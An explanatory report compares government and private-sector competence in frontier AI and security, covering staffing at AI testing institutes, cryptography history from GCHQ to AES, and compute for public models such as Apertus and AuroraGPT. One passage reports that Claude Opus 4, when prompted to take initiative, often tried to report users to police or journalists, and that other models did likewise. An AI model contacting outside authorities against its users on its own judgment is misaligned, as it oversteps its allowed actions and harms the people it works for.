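# Government agencies and private companies compared: technical competence in frontier AI research and security engineering

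## What is being compared and where the experts work

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies, most of them American, build nearly all of these models. Governments also have technical staff, including codebreakers, weapons scientists and network defenders, and since 2023 several governments have set up small institutes to test AI models. Officials need to know which side has the stronger people and the better results to decide how far they can rely on companies to test new models and guard them against theft, and how much of that work the state could do itself.

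The state had the experts in some earlier strategic technologies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and that the early internet came out of research at DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Companies, by contrast, have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's models. The report calls the result "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect national security, but the companies have most of the technical knowledge.

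### Five abilities

"Technical competence" is too broad a basis for comparison because it covers at least five abilities, and an organisation can be excellent at one and poor at another.

1. Training frontier models means gathering data, keeping enormous numbers of chips running together for weeks or months, and knowing which design choices still work at that scale. The product is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model.
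2. Evaluating models means running structured tests of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. This is harder than handing the model an exam. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) explained in a May 2026 paper that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model before they see its best performance. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because a right answer may come from brute force and a wrong one from a badly written question.
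3. Finding software flaws means discovering vulnerabilities, the mistakes in a program that an attacker can use. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the program's maker has no fix for it. Spies and defenders need the same skill here and do opposite things with the result.
4. Defending systems is the daily work of security engineering: designing, building and running systems so that they withstand attack. An attacker needs one way in. A defender has to look after every machine on the network, including the old ones that nobody dares to switch off.
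5. Protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services overlaps with ordinary defence, but the opponent is a state, which can spend years on one target and can recruit an employee instead of breaking a password. Vetting people and catching spies count for as much as good code.

### The main institutions

On the public side, these are the bodies that matter most:

- The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks.
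- GCHQ is the British signals intelligence agency. Its public cyber defence arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian body that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models.
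- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same job for the British government.
- DARPA funds speculative research, mostly by outside teams. A sister agency, IARPA, does so for the intelligence agencies.
- The US Department of Energy's national laboratories, Los Alamos among them, do research on energy, basic science and nuclear weapons.

By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The new name fits a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office was still called CAISI during most of the events relevant here.

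Among the companies, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also train large models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run much of the computing infrastructure that other organisations rent, so they have large security teams. CrowdStrike sells security services.

Some organisations fit neither category. The American government sponsors research centres run by independent bodies, such as MITRE, the RAND Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Others are universities and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates frontier models.

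### Where the experts work

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in November 2025, is probably the fullest public attempt to locate the experts. It examines whom the US government could call on in an AI emergency, and draws on interviews with current and former US officials, consultations with experts outside government, and public documents. It covers only US citizens, because work on a classified incident usually requires a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background check.

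They concluded that the overwhelming majority of American AI expertise sits outside the federal government, and that private companies have the highest concentration of it. CAISI, which one interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI, had slightly more than 20 staff. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and their peers employed hundreds of researchers working directly on safety and security.

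Those two numbers are not directly comparable. CAISI is one office, and the government has other AI staff at DARPA, the NSA and the national laboratories. One interviewee thought the laboratories had more expertise than outsiders realise and were less affected by the shortage. On the other side, the "hundreds" seem to include foreign nationals, whom the exercise was meant to exclude, but neither correction comes close to closing the gap.

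A larger caveat is that the finding covers only "AI security talent", defined as people who can identify, reduce and respond to AI risks that threaten national security. The eight categories of expert include people who test models, people who harden AI systems against attack and people who secure model weights. No category covers people who make models more capable or who look for flaws in ordinary software. The finding is therefore good evidence about evaluating and defending AI systems, but it doesn't show who is best at breaking into a network. The case that companies lead in training has to rest on the models they have built.

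LawAI found that government agencies have strong staff in conventional cyber security but few people skilled in both cyber security and AI. One interviewee said the cyber agencies were acutely short of people who could manage a project combining the two. Such people are extremely rare everywhere, so the shortage is only partly a failure of government. It is still a problem in an emergency, because specialists from the two fields need longer to develop a shared technical language than a crisis is likely to last.

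The restriction to citizens also understates the private lead, because adding non-citizens back would mostly add people to companies and universities. Most people in the United States with a doctorate in AI were born abroad, and immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups. LawAI infers that much of this talent cannot help in a classified emergency, which goes a little too far because people born abroad can become citizens. Britain has a similar problem. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long and restrictive clearance procedures can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings.

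"Outside government" also covers more than companies. LawAI counts the national laboratories as part of government and MITRE, RAND and Lincoln Laboratory as outside it, although the government sponsors all of them. Counting those three as government would make the public sector look somewhat stronger, especially in staff with security clearances, who make up a much larger share of the workforce at these centres than at ordinary companies.

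### What the companies lack

Egan and colleagues agree that companies have the AI expertise. But they think companies lack the national security expertise, commercial incentive and legal authority to manage risks to the country as a whole.

Their best example is nuclear weapons. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to assess whether its models pose nuclear risks. A company can ask its own model about bomb design, but it cannot easily tell which answers would help somebody build a bomb, because much of the knowledge needed to grade them is classified. The evaluation therefore needs both people who know the model and weapons experts with access to classified information, and only the government employs those weapons experts. The same reasoning applies, probably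 with less force, to biological weapons and to the methods of foreign hackers.

Of the three shortcomings, only the missing expertise bears on who is more competent. The other two, incentives and authority, are arguments about who should be in charge. An engineer with no commercial reason to fix a problem may still be able to fix it, and an agency with full legal authority may have nobody who knows how.

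### Newer counts

The numbers have changed since November 2025, mostly on the private side. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported, citing the company's filing for a stock market listing, that Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. That total includes all staff, such as salespeople and lawyers, so it doesn't show how many work in research or security.

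Counts of UK AISI's staff differ. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. By either count, Anthropic alone added about forty times that many people in 21 months. The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for AI, had more than 100 experts in late 2025, according to Egan and colleagues.

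CAISI has not published a recent staff count. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which would give CAISI around 30 people if UK AISI has about 100. In November, ABC News described CAISI as a "tiny" division that had lost staff and had no permanent leader. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that people who can test and evaluate models are even harder to bring into government than other recruits, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Wallich writes that safety headcount across public institutions does not keep pace with private AI development.

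### Why the comparison is hard to measure

The most serious gap in all these counts is the NSA. LawAI notes that experts widely regard it as one of the most powerful cyber actors in the world and that it has an AI Security Center, but its secrecy makes the size of its talent pool hard to estimate. Any claim that the private sector is ahead in finding flaws or breaking into networks therefore rests on incomplete evidence, though the missing evidence does not show that the NSA is ahead.

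The officials LawAI interviewed said that no comprehensive database of cleared AI security experts exists, and that agencies often don't know one another's technical strengths. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had significant trouble identifying its own AI workforce.

Companies hide things for other reasons. They are reluctant to disclose where their experts work, because a cluster of specialists gives away what the company plans to sell. They have also stopped publishing most of their research, according to the AI researcher David Krueger, whose testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee is on openparliament.ca. Perhaps five years earlier, Krueger said, they published most of it, and the whole research community understood how the most advanced systems worked. (Krueger had no doubt about the distribution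 of talent, and called it "a huge imbalance" in the companies' favour.)

Candour can also damage a company's reputation. Egan and colleagues describe how Anthropic was criticised after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Other researchers then found similar behaviour in several leading models whose makers had not disclosed it. Anyone who judged the companies by their disclosures would have marked down the one that had tested most thoroughly.

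Outsiders can't be sure how much government testers get to see. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI says it has "privileged access" to the companies' approaches to development. Both may be true if the access covers safeguards but not training methods. The difference matters for judging whether a government institute could learn to build such a model.

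Headcount is the easiest measure of technical competence to find, but it may be becoming less useful. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A company selling shares has an incentive to publish such numbers, and more code is not the same as more useful work. Still, if engineers now direct AI systems that write much of the code, a team's strength depends heavily on which models it can use. Some agencies were behind on access at first. IFP found, for example, that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, weeks after its release.

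Headcount also doesn't measure quality. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports a widespread view that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. When people move this freely, a good part of an agency's apparent competence comes from companies, and the agency can lose it in a few resignations. Pay is no better a measure, because companies with AI products to sell will offer far more than a ministry can for the same skill.

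That leaves an organisation's results, which are the best evidence available: the models it trained, the flaws it found, the attacks it stopped and the secrets it lost. The public sees these unevenly. Companies advertise their successes, while intelligence agencies usually keep theirs quiet. An agency's leak makes the news if it is big enough. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Judging the NSA and GCHQ fairly can mean waiting decades for their files to open.

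## Cryptography: how far ahead the intelligence agencies were

For decades GCHQ and the NSA worked in secret on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Researchers at universities and companies later discovered much of the same mathematics independently and published it. Some of the agencies' files are now public, so for a few discoveries one can compare dated documents from both sides and measure the agencies' lead in years.

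### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. For an army, this meant producing, guarding and delivering huge quantities of keys. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, assumed the same until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, an American company's research arm. The report, as Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, described a telephone line to which the listener adds noise. The listener knows the noise and can subtract it, while an eavesdropper hears a garbled signal. The callers don't need to share a secret because the receiver takes part in the encryption.

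Ellis wondered whether ordinary digital messages could work the same way. He thought of the question in bed one night and proved in a few minutes that it was possible. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, describes a hypothetical system with three enormous public look-up tables. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to scramble the message. The receiver unscrambles it with the third table, which works only for someone who knows the original random number. An eavesdropper with all three tables would have to search through them entry by entry. The tables would be far too large to build, so Ellis had proved only that such a system could exist.

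Clifford Cocks, also at GCHQ, made it practical in November 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a method in which the receiver picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and sends out the product N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. For example, if the primes are 3 and 5, N is 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the power 15, which gives 32,768, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver, who knows the primes, calculates that 8 cubed leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and that 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves those remainders when divided by 5 and 3 is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes, which is easy for 15 but infeasible for a well-chosen number with many hundreds of digits.

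A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method in January 1974. He later found a simpler one, in which two people each send one number and both end up with the same secret key.

Outside the agencies, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and the key-exchange method that November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed with RSA in April 1977. Ellis calls Cocks's method a special case of RSA. GCHQ was ahead by nearly six and a half years on the general idea and by a little over three years on RSA. The documents show a lead of only three months on key exchange, because Williamson didn't write up the method until August 1976. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

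GCHQ disclosed none of this until December 1997. The dates come from its own papers, but Diffie, who was among those with the most credit to lose, accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts considered the claim valid.

GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography first but did not fully recognize its importance. Two months after Diffie and Hellman made the idea public, Williamson wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because nobody could prove that the method was secure. Ellis declines to discuss applications, so GCHQ may have used the method in ways that remain secret. He concedes that GCHQ had not anticipated one family of public-key schemes, which Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented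 in 1977 and which turned out to be weak. He also does not claim that GCHQ invented digital signatures. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits those to Diffie and Hellman, and calls the pair's ideas the foundation of most security protocols regularly used on the internet.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could use. There was little commercial or academic expertise in encryption, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, so the bureau asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. IBM's cipher won and became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

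DES encrypts a message in 16 rounds with a 56-bit key. Its core is a set of eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The tables were public, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in them. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

The real reason was an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which can be illustrated on a small scale with a made-up table that turns three bits into two. The "difference" between two strings of bits has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match.

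| Two inputs that differ in the last bit | Their outputs | Difference between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 01 and 10 | 11 |
| 010 and 011 | 11 and 00 | 11 |
| 100 and 101 | 00 and 11 | 11 |
| 110 and 111 | 10 and 11 | 01 |

Before a message enters the table, the cipher mixes in a secret key by flipping every message bit that lines up with a 1 in the key. The attacker doesn't know the key, and so doesn't know what goes into the table. But if the attacker encrypts two messages that differ only in the last bit, the key flips the same bits in both, so the two table inputs also differ only in the last bit, whatever the key is. In three rows out of four the outputs then differ by 11, so the attacker can predict that difference with 75% confidence.

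The exception reveals even more about the key. If the messages 000 and 001 produce outputs that differ by 01, the table inputs must have been 110 and 111, because no other row fits. The first message was all zeros, so its table input equals the key. This one pair of messages therefore narrows the eight possible keys to two, 110 and 111.

A real cipher has many rounds, and the attacker sees only the output of the last one. The attacker therefore predicts the most likely difference at each table and multiplies the probabilities. If each prediction has a 75% chance of being right, sixteen in a row have a 1% chance of all being right, which is enough for an attacker with a few thousand messages. At 25% each, the chance is about one in four billion. The defence is to choose tables in which no difference is very likely, and to wire them together so that every attack has to pass through many of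 them.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. It could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. When they later extended the attack to the full 16 rounds of DES, it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted on the victim's own machine.

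That near miss was deliberate. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, published the design rules in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the IBM team knew the attack by 1974, 16 years before the public did, and called it the "T attack". One rule capped the likelihood of any difference at 8 in 32, or 25%. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because anybody who read them could have worked out the attack and used it on other ciphers, including American ones.

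It's less clear how far the NSA was ahead of IBM. Coppersmith says the IBM designers knew of the attack but does not say when the NSA learned of it. The usual interpretation is that the agency already knew. The staff report in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) is consistent with that. It says IBM told critics that sensitive information had emerged while the NSA was testing the algorithm, and that the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss it. Accounts also conflict over who strengthened the tables, known as S-boxes. The Senate staff found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with them and that IBM had made all the decisions. But Dickie George, a technical director at the NSA who had worked on the evaluation, said in 2011 that the agency itself "had to change the S-boxes", according to Route Fifty's *NSA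 reveals its secret* (2011). Whichever account is right, IBM's team knew of the attack by 1974, so the 16-year gap was between those who knew the secret, including IBM, and everyone else.

The NSA was a skilled adviser but not a neutral one, because it wanted a cipher that could be broken only by brute force, or trying every key. According to an NSA history quoted by SolarSPELL, an educational library, the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman objected for years that this was too short. In 1998, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*, a $220,000 machine could find a DES key in a few days. The outsiders had been right about the key length, though wrong to suspect that the tables were weak.

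The designers of DES had not anticipated every attack. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, found another one, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less text than differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith describes a stricter rule that would have protected DES better against linear cryptanalysis, but as far as he could recall, the team had not used it. The NSA might still have known of the attack. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since the 1970s, and Coppersmith chose not to answer.

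### The correction to SHA

The third episode concerns a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Software signs and compares fingerprints instead of whole documents, so nobody should be able to find a collision, which is a pair of messages with the same fingerprint. With a 160-bit fingerprint, an attacker who tries messages at random needs about 2^80 attempts to find one.

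NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design, in 1993. Two years later it issued a correction that added only a one-bit rotation, and it did not specify the technical weakness the change was meant to fix. Cryptographers now call the original SHA-0 and the corrected version SHA-1.

Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux worked out the purpose of the rotation in 1998. SHA-0 expands 16 message words, each 32 bits long, into 80 words. Without the rotation, the bits in each position depend only on earlier bits in the same position, so an attacker can study each position separately. In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, Chabaud and Joux checked all 65,536 patterns that a single position allows and found 128 that suited their method. Their resulting attack needed about 2^61 steps, roughly half a million times fewer than random search. The rotation mixes the positions together, and against SHA-1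 their method did no better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that the correction had made the function safer.

The NSA's lead here was about three years, or two if one counts a similar attack that the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found in 1997. The agency had also made the mistake itself, and took two years to catch it. Chabaud and Joux, who caught up and published what the NSA had kept quiet, worked at the Centre d'Électronique de l'Armement, a French military research centre, not at a company or a university.

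### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The government worried that criminals would buy it, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. So that the police could decrypt it, every call began with a 128-bit block containing the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that call in encrypted form (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). With a warrant, the police could look up the serial number, obtain that chip's master key from two government agencies and recover the key for the call.

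The scheme depended on callers sending the block, so a Clipper chip decrypted nothing until it received a block it accepted as valid. But the receiving chip couldn't check the encrypted call key, because it didn't hold the other chip's master key. It could check only the checksum, a short number calculated from the call key and some other data.

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, saw that a 16-bit checksum was short enough to defeat by trial and error. It has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a block of random bits will pass about once in 65,536 attempts, and anyone with a chip can keep feeding it random blocks until one passes. That block is useless to the police, but Skipjack still fully protects the call. At an assumed speed of 25 attempts a second, the search takes about 44 minutes. Every extra bit doubles the work, so a 32-bit checksum would take more than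 five years at that speed, and a 64-bit one longer than the age of the universe. The three fields already filled all 128 bits of the block, so the designers couldn't fit a longer checksum without enlarging it.

Blaze wrote this up in April 1994, a year after the government had announced Clipper, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page. NIST (1994) replied that the scheme still met its basic objective of secure communication that allowed lawful wiretaps. Perhaps the NSA had known about the limit and accepted that people with modest technical skill could use the strong cipher without giving the government a way to listen.

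The flaw was in the system around the cipher, which is a matter of security engineering, so it is weak evidence about the skill of the NSA's mathematicians. Blaze never broke Skipjack, the cipher itself, and when the NSA published it in 1998, cryptographers judged it strong for its key length, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021). Blaze also had help from the NSA, which lent him the hardware and agreed that he could publish. He doubts that his paper caused Clipper's failure. Customers did not want to pay for special chips when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and the central store of keys would have attracted thieves.

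### An open competition

By 1997 DES needed a replacement. Miles Smid, who ran the project at NIST, writes that the institute had learned from Clipper that it would be hard to win acceptance for a cipher the government had designed, tested and proposed itself. So NIST held an open contest for what became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. It received 15 complete entries from ten countries, submitted by academics and by companies such as IBM, Deutsche Telekom and Nippon Telegraph and Telephone. About seven months after NIST presented the entries, other cryptographers had claimed attacks on five of them.

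The NSA chose not to enter the AES competition. Smid notes that if it had won, foreigners might have thought the contest a sham. NIST still wanted the NSA's opinion of the entries, but the two agencies never settled what to do if the NSA found a weakness by classified methods. NIST might then have had to reject a cipher without being able to say why. This never happened, and in October 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

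In 2003 the American government approved AES for its own classified information, up to top secret with the longer keys. This is better evidence about the gap than any official's public statement, because if the NSA had known a practical way to break AES, it would have been risking top-secret files on the assumption that nobody else would find it. Two Belgians had designed the cipher and outsiders had tested it in the open, whereas in the 1970s the civilian side of government had needed the NSA to tell it whether a cipher was any good.

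A competition does not guarantee quality. *Cryptographic competitions* (2020), a survey by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, points out that DES, which had a short key, also came from a competition.

Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, described a similar trend in 2010. IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief* reports him saying that the gap had been huge in the 1980s, but that by 2010 the two sides were "very close together", with the NSA a handful of years ahead. Snow was loyal to his old agency and could not show his evidence. But he plausibly attributed the remaining lead to the NSA reading everything that outsiders publish and publishing nothing in return, an explanation ADTmag (2010) also recorded.

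### How far the lesson reaches

Cryptography shows that a secret lead can last many years and that outsiders can badly misjudge it in the meantime. The unexplained numbers in the DES tables were the best work in the field, but before 1990 they looked like sabotage to many capable people. Anyone judging GCHQ by its publications in 1980 would have left it out of the history of public-key encryption. Outsiders could be misjudging the NSA's work on AI in the same way today.

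The surviving record may also understate the agencies' lead. Ellis explains that they release a secret only when they're sure that keeping it brings no further benefit, so discoveries that still matter are missing from the record. Schneier, in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA had some techniques that academics lacked. But the record could also overstate the lead, because an agency has little reason to publicise what outsiders found first. The gaps in the four episodes, roughly six, sixteen, three and zero years, don't show a steady decline, and the case that the lead shrank rests more on AES and the growth of public research. George also said that the NSA lost its monopoly after DES, because DES gave outsiders a problem to work on.

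One reason to doubt that the agencies have a comparable lead in building frontier models is that training one takes computing power on a scale that is very hard to buy, house and run in secret. Ellis worked out his idea in a few minutes and Cocks needed only a few pages for his, so nobody outside their agency could have noticed. An agency mathematician might well have a better idea for training a model, but would still need the machines to test it.

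Second, the NSA's old advantage depended on everyone else publishing. AI companies now publish so little, as Krueger testified, that an agency can no longer keep up just by reading. The companies now have the advantage in this field, because they read the public literature and keep their own results to themselves.

Neither reason applies strongly to finding flaws in software. Like codebreaking, that work has traditionally needed small teams, patience and modest equipment. Hacking tools stolen from the NSA gave outsiders a rare look at the agency's skill in it. If a government has a large secret technical lead, it is more likely to be in finding such flaws than in training models.

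## Training large models: national laboratories and companies

No government has announced a frontier model, and the data centre for a secret one would be hard to hide. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI measured the largest AI sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. To train a frontier model openly, a government would need chips, electricity, data, and engineers who can keep a very large training run going for months.

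A model's design largely determines how much computing it needs. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, using text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard design takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Apertus, a Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to its developers' estimate of 6.74 × 10^24. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in training. A single H100 would need more than 500 years to train Apertus, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

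### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public count of machines that can train large models. It lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. Each system had to use AI chips, be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its time. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the listed computing power in 2019. By March 2025 their share had fallen to about 15%, and companies owned about 80%.

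At the start of 2019, the leading machine was Summit, which had 27,648 AI chips and cost about $200 million. It was at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025, the leading machine was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The performance of the best company machines had grown 2.7-fold a year and that of the best public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio of company to public performance had grown by about 40% a year.

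The list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, so the exact shares are uncertain. It probably overstates the public sector's share, because governments tend to publish details of their machines and companies often don't.

Epoch AI's page on ownership by sector still lists the private share as 80% for 2025. By the end of that year, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many governments outside the United States support "sovereign AI" projects, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of these projects.

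Single sites have grown even faster. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equal to about 760,000 H100s, about 17 times El Capitan's roughly 44,000. By November the three largest sites, all built for AI companies, each had more than 800 megawatts of power for their computers, about as much as San Diego uses on average.

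A developer can train a frontier model without owning many chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A government could do the same, but it would need a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's commitments for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly half of them to serve customers. If all of that hardware could have worked on one job, it could have done the arithmetic for training Apertus in under three hours.

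### Apertus

Apertus is still the best evidence that public institutions can train a large model from start to finish. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. They trained the larger version on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer that ranks among the ten most powerful in the world.

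*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to respect the wishes of website owners and work in many languages. Its developers used only openly available data. If a website's owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, they also removed that site from copies of the web made in earlier years. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. To keep the model from memorizing whole passages, the developers used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model during training. They published the weights, the training code and the scripts that rebuild the data, which very few companies do.

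The engineering problems give a good idea of what "keeping a run going" means. At full speed each chip processed 723 tokens a second. At that rate 4,096 chips need 59 days for 15 trillion tokens. The team estimates that the job realistically takes 90 days, even with everything set up, because of failures, restarts and other overheads. The early runs had several faults:

- A bug in the driver for the Nvidia chips flooded some processors with interruptions and slowed the run unpredictably. The engineers switched off the feature that caused it.
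- A flaw in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines until the engineers patched it.
- The file storage was too slow for the training data, so the team moved the data to flash drives.
- The operating system kept copies of files in memory that the AI chips needed. The engineers wrote a check that rejected any machine with less than 90% of that memory free.

The team expected a failure every few hours, so the software saved the state of the model every 250 steps. The team chose this interval using a standard formula that balances the seconds each save takes against the work a crash would destroy. By the end, throughput was steady. The staff of a public computing centre, with some help from industry partners, had done the kind of work that company engineers do.

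The Swiss engineers trained Apertus on a much smaller scale, though. With the same failure rate per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would break down every few minutes instead of every few hours, so saving and restarting as they did would take up most of the time. Apertus therefore doesn't show whether its engineers could manage a run of that size.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests and that, in several settings, it beat models whose makers publish the weights but not the data. It was worse than all of those models at recognising veiled toxic language. The comparisons are with other open models up to about its size, and nobody involved presented it as a rival to the best company models.

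### AuroraGPT

The American attempt at a large public model had more computing power available but a less impressive result. In November 2023, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that scientists at the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had begun to train a one-trillion-parameter model for scientific work on Aurora, the laboratory's new supercomputer. Training had started on 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes, each with several chips, and would expand from there.

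The models that followed were much smaller. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* set a target of 2 trillion tokens for each model, and the facility later reported that the developers had trained one model on that amount. Slides titled *AuroraGPT: Training Foundation Models on Supercomputers* show a 2-billion-parameter model that trained stably on 7 trillion tokens, using up to 520 nodes. Argonne National Laboratory published an instruction-following version called AuroraGPT-7B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It has less than a hundredth of the parameters announced in 2023, and its page showed 26 downloads in a month. Argonne may have larger unpublished models.

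A lack of raw computing power doesn't explain this. At six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than twice as many as Apertus took. Aurora, an exascale machine, is at least twice as powerful as Alps by the usual measure for scientific computing.

This is partly because Aurora uses Intel chips, while most AI software was written for Nvidia's. The developers had to adapt existing tools, including the code for Meta's Llama 3 model, and build others that work on any chip. Indexing the 2 trillion tokens, an early step, took about an hour each time until debugging cut it to two minutes. The team solved these ordinary problems, but a company that rents Nvidia chips avoids many of them.

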